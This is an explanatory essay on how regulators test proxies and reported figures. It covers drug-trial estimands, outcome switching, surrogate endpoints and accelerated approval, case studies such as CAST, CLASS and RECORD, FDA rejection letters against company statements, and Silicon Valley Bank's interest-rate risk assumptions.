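A company can try to answer the regulator's question but end up answering a different one because it did not collect enough data. Mitroiu and colleagues compared 34 disease guidelines from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, with company files for a recently approved drug in each disease. The trials in those files all predated the draft of E9(R1). The EMA advised a treatment policy strategy in 13 guidelines and a hypothetical strategy in none, yet 25 of the 34 company files used a hypothetical strategy, often combined with others.

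The reviewers blame incomplete follow-up for most of the mismatch. Companies usually meant to answer a treatment policy question, but they lacked measurements for patients who had dropped out and used statistical methods to fill in the missing results. In the knee-pain trial, losing track of the 30 patients who stopped would leave data only for the 70 who did well. Modeling the missing patients as if they were like the others would give 0.80, even though the company had meant to estimate 0.53.

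Mitroiu and colleagues also allow for less troubling explanations. Some companies may have followed advice from the FDA or another regulator, and a single strategy may not suit every event in a trial. Treatment policy, for instance, does not work for a pain score that is missing because the patient has died. The reviewers often could not tell from the files why a company chose its strategy.

The label on an analysis did little to show which patients it included. Companies used terms such as "intention to treat", which normally means analyzing all patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. But Mitroiu and colleagues found five different definitions under this and similar names, including one limited to patients who had taken at least one dose and had measurements from before and after treatment started. A regulator who knows in advance which patients the company must follow,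 and for how long, can catch the problem while there is still time to collect the data.

### Agreeing on the protocol before the trial

Companies can discuss all of this with regulators before a trial. In the US, a company may ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment, in which the two try to agree on the design and size of a trial that could support approval. The agreement can cover who may enter the trial, the dose, the outcomes and the planned analyses, according to draft FDA guidance quoted in comments by the industry group BIO (2016). The procedure also protects companies. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* explains that Congress created it after companies complained that regulators were changing their requirements late in the process.

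A written agreement gives the regulator something to compare with the final report. Suppose the knee-pain company agreed in its protocol to measure pain at week 12, but its report highlights better sleep at week 6. The report alone might make the trial look successful, but by checking the protocol, the regulator can see that the company changed its outcome and ask what happened to pain.

Outcome switching, or changing outcomes after seeing the results, can make a useless drug look effective by chance. If the drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks successful is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). A company that reported only that outcome would be giving accurate data about a question it chose because the answer was good.

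A company that has fixed the outcome can still choose among statistical methods or ways of counting patients who stop, so E9(R1) calls for a plan detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the analysis exactly. In the final report, the company should label each analysis as planned, added before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment, or added afterwards.

Lilly's later announcement, *Lilly's triple agonist, retatrutide, successful in two additional Phase 3 obesity trials* (2026), shows why these labels are useful. In one of the trials, Lilly had planned to count every heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death during the treatment period, whether or not patients were still taking their assigned treatment. There were 27 on retatrutide and 23 on placebo, and the ratio was 1.12, where above 1 means a higher rate on the drug. An unplanned analysis that excluded events more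 than 35 days after a patient stopped treatment gave 0.92. A broader measure of heart problems favored retatrutide in both analyses (0.82 and 0.73). All four results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Because Lilly labelled the second analysis as unplanned, readers can see that 1.12 is the result for the question it had set in advance.

Plans sometimes have to change for good reasons. Among the trials that Cro and colleagues reviewed, eight had intercurrent events that their planned estimands didn't cover. The FDA recommends that companies record a change to the estimand as a protocol amendment and explain how it affects the question. Under a special protocol assessment, the company and the FDA can agree to changes in writing. The FDA can withdraw its agreement in some cases, but has done so less than 1 percent of the time, according to the Center for Biosimilars' *FDA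 Finalizes Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry*.

### Someone still has to compare

Many trials also have a public record of their plans. According to Catalog of Bias, a reference site on errors in medical research, a 2007 US law made registration mandatory for trials in the country. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a checklist for trial reports, lists the registration number and where to find the protocol and analysis plan among the items to report.

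Such records expose a switch only if someone compares them with the results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They looked for planned outcomes that a trial's researchers had not reported and new outcomes that the researchers had added without saying so. The project's website reports that 58 of the 67 trials (87 percent) had such discrepancies. These figures don't show how many changes were deliberate or how many would have altered a trial's conclusion.

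All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT standards, but they rejected most of the letters the team wrote to correct the record, according to The Publication Plan's *Disparities claimed between stance and action on clinical trial outcome reporting* (2019). A regulator has more power than an outside letter writer because it can refuse to approve a drug until the company explains the change.

### A precise question can still be the wrong one

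Agreeing in advance fixes the question, even if it is a bad one. A company and a regulator could agree on a laboratory value that turns out to have little to do with survival. They could also choose a sensible outcome but the wrong strategy. Kahan and colleagues describe a drug that causes severe side effects in most patients but helps the few who can tolerate it. A principal stratum analysis would show a benefit, and doctors who relied on it might harm most of the people they treated.

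Treatment policy is not always the safe choice either. The FDA warns about this in trials that aim to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Suppose patients improve by 1.0 point on the old drug and 0.6 on the new one. If half of each group switches to the same third medicine and improves by 0.8, the averages become 0.9 and 0.7. The difference between the drugs appears to shrink from 0.4 to 0.2 because half the patients in each group switched to the same medicine.

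Companies help choose the question, since they design the trials and propose the estimands. A company will often know which version of the question is likely to favor its drug. The FDA wants the clinical question to come first, and warns against letting the available data or the method of analysis decide it. But it accepts that the company and the agency may need another estimand if they can't reliably estimate the one they prefer. This is reasonable, since a poor answer to the right question may be useless, but it lets a company argue that the harder question is impossible to answer.

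Kahan and colleagues recommend involving patients, health professionals and statisticians in choosing the question, though they may not all want to know the same thing. Mitroiu and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know a drug's effect regardless of whether people stay on it, and a patient who wants to know its effect on people who can stay on it. In the knee-pain trial, the answer would be 0.53 for the regulator and 0.74 for the patient. The company can report both as long as it names the main question in the protocol before seeing either answer.

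## Drug regulation: testing whether a marker stands in for the patient's outcome

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, and the FDA approved both on that evidence. Many doctors prescribed them to survivors, believing that suppressing the beats would reduce deaths.

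The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that belief in people with weakened hearts who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats fell sharply could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had reduced their extra beats or to a matching placebo. The researchers were so confident the drugs were safe that they initially planned to test only whether the drugs helped.

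They stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, after patients had been in it for an average of 10 months. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) gave the final count in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
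| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs failed to save lives even though they had suppressed extra beats in every patient who entered the randomized stage. The assumption that changing this marker would prevent deaths was therefore false.

The researchers continued testing a third drug, moricizine, and had to stop again. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. Encainide's manufacturer took it off the US market in 1991. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders, but its label warns of the deaths in the trial.

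### Why correlation is not enough

A marker can predict death accurately in untreated patients and still mislead a regulator about a drug. Suppose 300 of 1,000 untreated patients have a marker. Within a year, 10 percent of those 300 die, as do 4 percent of the 700 without it. A new drug reduces the number of patients with the marker to 100, but it also damages the heart independently of the marker, which adds 3 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death.

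| | Deaths with the marker | Deaths without the marker | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 300 × 10% = 30 | 700 × 4% = 28 | 58 |
| Drug, as predicted from the marker | 100 × 10% = 10 | 900 × 4% = 36 | 46 |
| Drug, with the added risk | 100 × 13% = 13 | 900 × 7% = 63 | 76 |

A company that measured only the marker would expect the drug to prevent 12 deaths, but the drug causes 18. The marker correlates with death even among treated patients. Thirteen percent of those with the marker die, compared with 7 percent of those without it, so a researcher who looked only at treated patients would find the marker as useful as before.

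A harmless drug can also fail to prevent deaths, because the marker may not be a step in how the disease kills but only a sign of it, as a fever is a sign of infection. If the 200 patients who lose the marker still have a 10 percent risk of death, there are 10 + 20 + 28 = 58 deaths, the same as without the drug.

### How statisticians test a surrogate

The statistician Ross Prentice set out a formal test in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). By his definition, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main criterion for checking this is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment a patient received, then:

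P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The main criterion is that once a researcher knows a patient's marker status, knowing whether the patient took the drug should not change the estimated risk of death. The marker must also carry information about the outcome, so P(T | S) can't equal P(T). The drug in the example fails the main criterion because patients with the marker have a 10 percent risk of death without the drug and a 13 percent risk with it.

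The criterion is hard to apply. A trial would have to be very large to rule out a small leftover effect, and researchers with outcome data on that many patients would hardly need the surrogate. Comparing patients by their marker after treatment also undoes some of the benefit of randomization. Suppose the 300 patients with the marker include 200 mild cases with an 8 percent risk and 100 severe cases with a 14 percent risk. A drug that clears the marker in the mild cases and lowers their risk to 4 percent leaves only severe cases with the marker. Although the drug has harmed nobody, treated patients who still have the marker have a 14 percent risk, compared with 10 percent for untreated patients with the marker.

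Another approach, trial-level validation, asks whether drugs that improved the marker more in past trials also improved the outcome more. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) developed the method in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*. In simplified form, for each trial i, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate (aᵢ) and on the true outcome (bᵢ), and fit a line through the results:

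bᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁aᵢ + eᵢ

Here λ₀ is the expected effect on the outcome when a drug doesn't change the surrogate, λ₁ is the change in that effect for each unit of change in the surrogate, and eᵢ is the part the line doesn't predict. The researchers calculate R², the share of the variation in b that the line explains. R² is near 1 if the surrogate predicted the outcome well across those trials, and near 0 if it hardly predicted it at all.

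Suppose that, per thousand patients, three earlier drugs cut the number with the marker by 50, 100 and 150 and prevented 3, 6 and 9 deaths. A straight line fits these results perfectly and predicts that a new drug, which cuts the number by 200, will prevent 12 deaths. But if the earlier drugs all worked in the same way and the new one, unlike them, also damages the heart, the prediction will be wrong. Validation is therefore specific to a disease and to a type of treatment.

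Many surrogates used in cancer research correlate only weakly with survival. In *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology*, Prasad, Kim and colleagues (2015) collected 65 published trial-level correlations and classed 34 as low (0.7 or less) and only 15 as high.

A surrogate can also make a drug look worse than it is. FDA officials quoted in RAPS's *FDA officials urge comprehensive approach* point to checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumors. These drugs have greatly extended survival without large effects on the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount. A regulator who relied on the response rate alone might have rejected some of them.

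### Accelerated approval

The FDA can accept a surrogate before anyone has validated it, through a pathway called accelerated approval that it created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. If the trial fails or the company never finishes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Most of these drugs treat cancer, but the FDA also used the pathway for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021.

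The surrogate is an open proxy because the FDA states the assumption that it predicts the patient's outcome, admits that this is uncertain and requires the company to test it. The company has to complete that test for the arrangement to work, but it has less reason to hurry once it is selling the drug. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* cites an analysis of 104 drugs whose confirmatory trials were incomplete in late 2022, an average of 20 months past their planned completion dates. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials, according to a government inspector's report described in CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*.

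Once doctors can prescribe a drug, few patients want to join a confirmatory trial and risk being assigned to the comparison group. The FDA therefore recommends that the trial be "well underway, if not fully enrolled" by the time of approval, according to RAPS's *FDA encourages RCTs in accelerated approval guidance*. Congress passed a law at the end of 2022 that, according to FDA guidance, gave the agency additional authority to get these trials finished on time.

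The FDA used this power in March 2024, when it refused to approve the lymphoma drug odronextamab because too few patients had joined the confirmatory trials (Goldberg, 2024, *Exercising new powers, FDA issues Complete Response Letters based on insufficient enrollment*).

### How many cancer drugs later helped patients

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one type of cancer. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43 percent). Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63 percent) to full approval. Companies had withdrawn another 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

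The drugs outside the 43 percent may still have helped patients, since some trials were unfinished and others had not measured survival well enough to detect a difference. But the gap between 20 and 29 shows that the FDA often accepted something else as confirmation. Of the 48 conversions to full approval that Liu and colleagues found over a longer period, 19 were based on survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies), and 7 on response rates. The FDA granted the remaining one even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

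*Cancer Drugs Approved Based on Surrogate Endpoint* gives a less favorable picture of drugs whose applications included a response rate. It counts 70 accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted to regular approval, 14 of them based on survival, 22 on progression-free survival and 34 on response rate again. In those 34 cases, the FDA had confirmed one proxy with more evidence of the same kind. A larger or longer trial that measures response rate can show that tumors shrink and stay small, but not that patients whose tumors shrink live longer.

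Accelerated approval requires a confirmatory trial, but regulators can also grant regular approval based on a surrogate without that requirement. Most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

### The case for accepting surrogates

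When a drug works, waiting for survival data also leads to deaths the drug could have prevented. In 1995 and 1996, the FDA approved the first protease inhibitors, a new class of HIV drugs, largely because they reduced the amount of virus in the blood and raised the number of immune cells. The US death rate from HIV fell by 47 percent between 1996 and 1997 as patients began taking the new drugs with older ones. Requiring long survival trials would have kept the drugs from many people who had no time to wait.

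The FDA approved imatinib in 2001 for chronic myeloid leukemia because it brought patients' blood counts back to normal and cleared cancerous cells. In a later trial, about 89 percent of newly diagnosed patients who started on imatinib were alive after five years. A drug's effect on survival can be hard to measure, however. Most patients in that trial's comparison group switched to imatinib, which would have hidden much of its effect.

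Beaver, Howie and colleagues at the FDA (2018) examined 93 accelerated approvals in *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval of Malignant Hematology and Oncology Drugs and Biologics*. Companies had confirmed a benefit for 51 of them (55 percent), a median of 3.4 years after approval, so patients had those drugs roughly three years earlier than they otherwise might have. The FDA's count is higher than Liu's partly because the agency accepts surrogates such as progression-free survival as confirmation.

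The Concorde trial, published in 1994, studied 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. They received the drug zidovudine either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment raised their immune cell counts, and the difference lasted. But after three years, 92 percent of those treated immediately were alive, compared with 94 percent of those who waited. Immune cell counts predicted who would become ill, but they did not show whether starting zidovudine early would help. The amount of virus in the blood later proved a much better guide.

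The case for surrogates is therefore strongest when a disease kills quickly and has no good treatment, the surrogate is close to the cause of death, and the effect is large. It is much weaker for a drug that shrinks tumors in a quarter of patients when other drugs already exist.

### Asking for the whole study: CLASS

A company that measures the right outcome can still answer an easier question by reporting a shorter period. Common painkillers such as ibuprofen and diclofenac can cause stomach ulcers that bleed or perforate. Pharmacia, the maker of celecoxib, had evidence that its drug caused fewer ulcers visible on camera. Many of these heal unnoticed, so they are only a surrogate for the dangerous ones. The Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) counted the dangerous ulcers directly.

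Silverstein, Faich and colleagues (2000) published the results in *Gastrointestinal Toxicity With Celecoxib vs Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs*. About 8,000 people with arthritis took celecoxib, ibuprofen or diclofenac. In six months, there were 11 serious ulcer complications among patients on celecoxib and 20 in a group of about the same size on the other two drugs. This difference could have been chance (P = 0.09), but celecoxib did significantly better on a broader measure that also included ulcers with symptoms.

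The FDA held the protocols and the complete data. CLASS was two trials, one for each comparison drug, and patients had stayed in them for up to 12 months in one and 15 months in the other. Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe compared the article with the FDA's material in *Are Selective COX 2 Inhibitors Superior to Traditional Non Steroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs?* (2002). Almost all the ulcer complications in the second half of the study had occurred in patients taking celecoxib, and the groups had similar numbers over the full period. The article had addressed only whether celecoxib was safer for six months, but people with arthritis often take painkillers for years.

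M. Michael Wolfe, a gastroenterologist, had co-written a favorable editorial accompanying the article. He learned of the longer results only when he served on an FDA advisory committee that reviewed the drug. The published figures were accurate, so he would not have noticed a problem in them.

The study's investigators defended the six-month cutoff by arguing that more patients had dropped out of the diclofenac group with stomach complaints, which removed the people most likely to develop serious ulcers and made the later comparison unfair to celecoxib. This is a real problem, and an estimand is meant to settle in advance how to handle it. But it justified publishing both results with an explanation, and the article reported only the six-month result. When the FDA revised celecoxib's label in 2002, it included the finding that the drug had not significantly reduced serious ulcer complications,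 and it kept the standard warning about stomach bleeding.

### Reading individual patient records: RECORD

Reviewers can also check whether a study counted its outcomes correctly. The FDA approved rosiglitazone for type 2 diabetes in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, pointed to RECORD, a large trial designed to measure heart disease. Home, Pocock and colleagues published its final results in 2009. Among 4,447 patients, 321 of those on rosiglitazone and 323 of those on older drugs had died of cardiovascular disease or been hospitalized for it.

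Patients and doctors in the RECORD trial knew who was taking which drug. A committee that did not know decided which events to count, but it could judge only the events and documents that the trial's staff sent it. The published totals therefore counted the events the committee had approved. Using them to determine how many patients had actually had heart trouble required assuming that staff had reported events equally well in both groups.

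Thomas Marciniak, a medical reviewer at the FDA, tested this by reading case report forms, the records that clinic staff fill in for each patient. In 2010 he told an advisory committee that he had found a dozen patients on rosiglitazone who appeared to have had serious heart problems that the trial had not counted. In his view, the errors favored rosiglitazone too often for the trial to be reliable. Readers of the published article could not have found these cases, because journals rarely receive the forms. The FDA restricted the drug later that year.

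The FDA also required an independent review of the trial. Researchers at Duke University searched the records again and reclassified the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues published the results in 2013. The relative risk of any of these events on rosiglitazone was 0.95, compared with 0.93 in the original analysis, and both figures were compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The agency lifted most of the restrictions that November.

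Marciniak had found a weakness in how the trial collected its evidence, but correcting the count barely changed the result. An overseer who finds errors in a sample of records still needs to find out whether correcting all the records would change the decision.

### What the FDA told companies and what companies told the public

When the FDA turns a drug down, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the problems. For decades, it usually kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's description. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA, compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs*. The letters contained 687 statements about deficiencies, and the press releases matched 93 of them (14 percent).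 Seven letters noted a higher death rate among treated patients, but only one company mentioned it.

FDA cited this study in July 2025, when it published more than 200 rejection letters and accused companies of often misrepresenting its reasons. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Improved Public Information About FDA Rejection Letters* (2025) points out that these letters concerned drugs FDA had since approved and that most were already public. In September 2025, FDA released 89 more, on pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new ones promptly. The newer letters let outsiders compare the company's account with FDA's while the drug's future is still undecided.

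| Drug | Reasons or concerns in the FDA's letter | The company's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Patritumab deruxtecan (lung cancer) | Manufacturing deficiencies, with a note that the confirmatory trial had missed an early target | Problems at an outside manufacturer, and none with the submitted efficacy or safety data |
| Vusolimogene oderparepvec (melanoma) | Patients too varied, and no way to separate the drug's effect from that of another drug | Broadly the same concerns |
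| Camrelizumab with rivoceranib (cancer), second rejection | Earlier manufacturing deficiencies still unresolved | No reasons disclosed |
| Bitopertin (a rare blood disease) | Uncertain whether the surrogate predicts a benefit | Published the letter itself |

The first three comparisons come from Oncology Pipeline's *Real transparency on FDA rejections*, and the last from BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Disc's Rare Blood Disease Drug Amid Reports of Prasad's Skepticism*. They show that some companies describe a rejection fairly, but a handful of well-known cases isn't enough to tell how common misleading announcements are.

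Patritumab deruxtecan is the hardest case to judge. Daiichi Sankyo and Merck applied for accelerated approval using a trial of 225 patients, in which tumors shrank in 29.8 percent, according to Merck's *Patritumab Deruxtecan BLA Submission Receives Complete Response Letter from FDA*. When the FDA rejected the application in June 2024, the companies blamed inspection findings at another firm's factory and said the FDA had identified no issues with the efficacy or safety data "submitted in the application".

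According to Oncology Pipeline, the FDA had also written that the confirmatory trial, HERTHENA-Lung02, failed to reach a preset threshold for progression-free survival at an interim analysis. The FDA recommended a meeting to discuss "alternative trial(s) that may verify clinical benefit" if it granted accelerated approval. The companies' statement was literally true, because the application did not include the results of HERTHENA-Lung02. But the statement covered only whether the FDA had found fault with the submitted data, and investors and patients also wanted to know whether the agency had doubts about the evidence to come.

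The companies have a reasonable defense. The FDA did list manufacturing deficiencies, and the missed threshold doesn't appear to have been a reason for the rejection. Researchers set a stricter standard for an early look at the data because repeated looks increase the chance of a false success, so missing it doesn't mean the trial failed. Publicizing interim results can also affect how doctors and patients behave for the rest of a trial. Merck (2024) announced in September that HERTHENA-Lung02 had met its target for progression-free survival. But the narrow wording left outsiders with too favorable a picture. That month, Oncology Pipeline's *Merck's patritumab-dxd case strengthens* described the rejection as "a technicality".

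Patients on patritumab deruxtecan went a median of 5.8 months before their cancer grew or they died, against 5.4 months on chemotherapy, a statistically significant gain in the surrogate. But median survival was almost the same, at 16.0 months against 15.9, as Targeted Oncology (2025) reports. The companies withdrew the application because of the survival results, and Merck's *Patritumab Deruxtecan Biologics License Application* describes this decision as unrelated to the 2024 letter.

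Publishing the letters gives companies a reason to word their announcements more carefully. The law firm Debevoise warns its clients in *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) that shareholders and prosecutors may cite any mismatch between a letter and a company's statements. Publication may also make companies more guarded with the FDA. One expert quoted in RAPS's *Expert* (2026) had already seen "a lot of retrenchment" from open discussion in meetings, as companies worried about what the minutes would record. That would be a serious drawback, since early discussion is how a regulator and a company agree on the question.

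Publishing rejection letters also has an uncertain legal basis. A lawyer interviewed in *FDA to publish CRLs 'promptly' as drugs are rejected* (Eglovitch, 2025) argued that it conflicts with the FDA's rules against revealing that an unapproved application exists. The agency stopped publishing letters in April 2026 after an unnamed company petitioned for a chance to review them first, then released 14 more in July, according to *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (Fierce Biotech, 2026). It has proposed a rule to strengthen the legal basis for publication and has asked Congress for explicit authority.

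Europe has a more settled system. The European Medicines Agency usually publishes an assessment when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws one, and it asks companies to justify each passage they want removed. In *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), the legal researcher Gabriela Lenarczyk recommends that the FDA adopt a similar procedure, with a fixed deadline and a short neutral summary of each refusal.

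### The FDA's position on surrogates in 2026

The FDA continues to approve drugs on surrogates. Vinay Prasad, who had made his name partly by criticizing surrogates, said after taking charge of the agency's biologics center that it would "always embrace surrogate endpoints", according to a headline in Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. In September 2026, the agency granted accelerated approval to a lung cancer drug (The Cancer Letter, *FDA grants accelerated approval to sevabertinib*, 2026) and to a drug combination for the blood cancer multiple myeloma (The Cancer Letter, *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM*, 2026).

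In draft guidance from August 2025, the FDA also recommended that companies running randomized cancer trials assess survival even when it is not the main outcome, so that reviewers can check whether a drug that delays tumor growth is shortening lives. That check would have revealed the problem with the drug in the worked example.

The FDA explained how it judges a surrogate when it rejected bitopertin in February 2026. The drug is for erythropoietic protoporphyria, a disease in which a substance called PPIX builds up in the blood and makes sunlight painful. The drug's developer, Disc Medicine, used the fall in PPIX as a surrogate. FDA (2026) asked whether the drug had changed the surrogate and whether a change of that size was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients.

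Bitopertin passed the first test. In the main trial, PPIX fell by about 40 percent on the higher dose, significantly more than on placebo, and a second trial supported the result. The FDA also accepted that there was a strong biological reason to expect lower PPIX to help. But it found no evidence in either trial that patients with larger falls in PPIX did better on measures of time in sunlight. It called the 40 percent fall "relatively modest" and concluded that nobody knew whether a fall of that size was enough to help patients.

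The missing association is weaker evidence against bitopertin than it may seem, because a trial could miss a real benefit if people who have learned to fear the sun stay indoors even after their tolerance improves. The FDA acknowledged part of this difficulty by referring to the outcomes "as measured in the trials". Analysts at Truist Securities thought the drug had met all the key criteria and told investors that the rejection was surprising, according to BioSpace. Industry had complained earlier that "reasonably likely" was an uncertain standard, according to a headline in Citeline's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval*, and the bitopertin case shows how much room that standard leaves for judgment.

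The decision meant a longer wait for patients. In *Disappointed by the FDA's ruling on an investigational EPP treatment*, Kristen Wheeden described the community's disappointment and affected families' fear of spring sunlight. Disc Medicine was already running another trial, APOLLO, and said it was confident in that trial. The FDA told the company that if APOLLO succeeded, the results could support a traditional approval, which would be based on how patients fared rather than on their PPIX levels.

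## Bank supervision: recalculating a risk figure under other assumptions

A bank supervisor who doubts a risk figure can often test it in an afternoon by repeating the calculation on the same data under other assumptions, while a drug regulator who doubts a surrogate may have to wait years for another trial. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, did not do this in time. SVB failed in March 2023 at an estimated cost of $16.1 billion to the US deposit insurance fund, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was SVB's main federal supervisor.

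The Federal Reserve published a review of its handling of SVB in April 2023. Because the Fed was judging its own work, Governor Michelle Bowman suggested that a third party examine it (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The two reviews agree on most of the facts below.

### A bank full of long-term securities

SVB's customers were mainly start-ups and their investors. When investment in technology boomed, these customers deposited the money they had raised. SVB's parent company grew by 271 percent from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, compared with 29 percent for the banking industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its review.

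SVB put much of this money into long-term mortgage securities issued by the government or its agencies. These carry little risk of default, but their price falls when interest rates rise, because new securities then pay more. SVB classified most of its securities as "held to maturity", which let it keep them on its balance sheet at roughly what it had paid, although it had to disclose the fall in their market value. That treatment makes sense only if the bank never has to sell. About 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, which could force the bank to sell.

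### Two measures of the same risk

Supervisors needed to know how much SVB could lose if interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* defines two measures that banks use to estimate this. Net interest income is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, and banks usually project it over the next year. Economic value of equity (EVE) is the present value of everything the bank will receive minus that of everything it will pay out.

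A rise in interest rates can increase a bank's net interest income but severely reduce the economic value of its equity. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 92 and equity of 8. It has lent 35 at rates that move with the market and put 65 into fixed-rate securities. If rates rise by 2 percentage points, the loans earn 0.7 more a year, and net interest income rises by the same amount if depositors don't ask for more interest.

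The securities pay the same as before, so the income measure shows no change in them, but their value has fallen. A security's duration, in years, is roughly the percentage of its value it loses for each percentage point that rates rise. SVB's held-to-maturity securities had an average duration of 6.2 years at the end of 2022. At that duration, a two-point rise takes about 12.4 percent, or 8.1, off the value of the invented bank's securities, which is slightly more than its equity.

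Even the gain in income depends on an assumption about depositors. If the bank has to pass on half the rate rise to keep them, it pays 0.92 more on deposits, and net interest income falls by 0.22.

SVB's board set a limit on net interest income but none on economic value of equity (EVE). It applied the income limit to a single scenario, in which rates fell gradually by 1 percentage point over 12 months. The board's main figure for interest-rate risk therefore estimated how much income the bank would lose if rates fell, but in 2022 they rose from 0.25 to 4.5 percent.

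### How one assumption moves the answer

Management had separate limits on EVE. To calculate EVE, a bank has to decide how long its deposits will stay at their present cost. Customers can withdraw most of them at any time, but many leave their money where it is for years, even at low interest. A bank with such customers keeps cheap funding while rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on its assets. The assumed length of this benefit is the duration of the deposits. A standard approximation is:

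change in EVE ≈ −(asset duration × assets − deposit duration × deposits) × change in rates

The invented bank's assets have an average duration of about 4 years, since the loans add almost nothing. The table shows the effect of the same 2-point rise under four assumptions about deposits.

| Assumed deposit duration | Calculation | Loss of EVE | Share of the equity of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | (400 − 0) × 0.02 | 8.0 | 100% |
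| 1 year | (400 − 92) × 0.02 | 6.2 | 77% |
| 2 years | (400 − 184) × 0.02 | 4.3 | 54% |
| 3 years | (400 − 276) × 0.02 | 2.5 | 31% |

The bank owns the same securities and owes the same deposits in every row. If its limit is a loss of 4, it exceeds the limit at a duration of 1 year and is comfortably within it at 3 years. Management's reported figure is accurate under the assumption management chose. The linking assumption is that depositors will behave as management assumed when rates rise.

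### What SVB changed in April 2022

SVB had broken its long-term risk limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. An internal chart of how a 1-percentage-point rise in interest rates would affect the bank's economic value of equity (EVE) shows EVE outside its limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. Management told the board's risk committee about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew.

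In April 2022, SVB lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, which reduced the risk its model showed without changing the balance sheet. The bank had some support for the change from a consultant's study of its deposits and an analysis by its own staff, but the Federal Reserve called the change poorly supported. Most of the deposits were too new to have a history, SVB's customers were unlike those of other banks, and rapidly rising interest rates tend to shorten deposit duration because customers have more to gain by moving their money.

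Between March and July 2022, SVB also removed all its hedges, contracts that would have protected its income if interest rates rose. Management expected rates to fall because long-term rates had dropped below short-term ones, which often happens before a recession. If rates fell, the hedges would have reduced the bank's income. But removing them lengthened the duration of the securities portfolio.

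If the invented bank similarly raised its assumed deposit duration from 1 to 3 years and dropped the hedges that had kept its asset duration at 4 instead of 4.5, its reported loss would fall from 6.2 to 3.5. If depositors then started moving their money and deposit duration went back to 1, the loss would be 7.2, worse than at the start. SVB's improvement was also temporary, because customers moved money into accounts that paid interest, the duration of deposits fell, and EVE broke its limits again.

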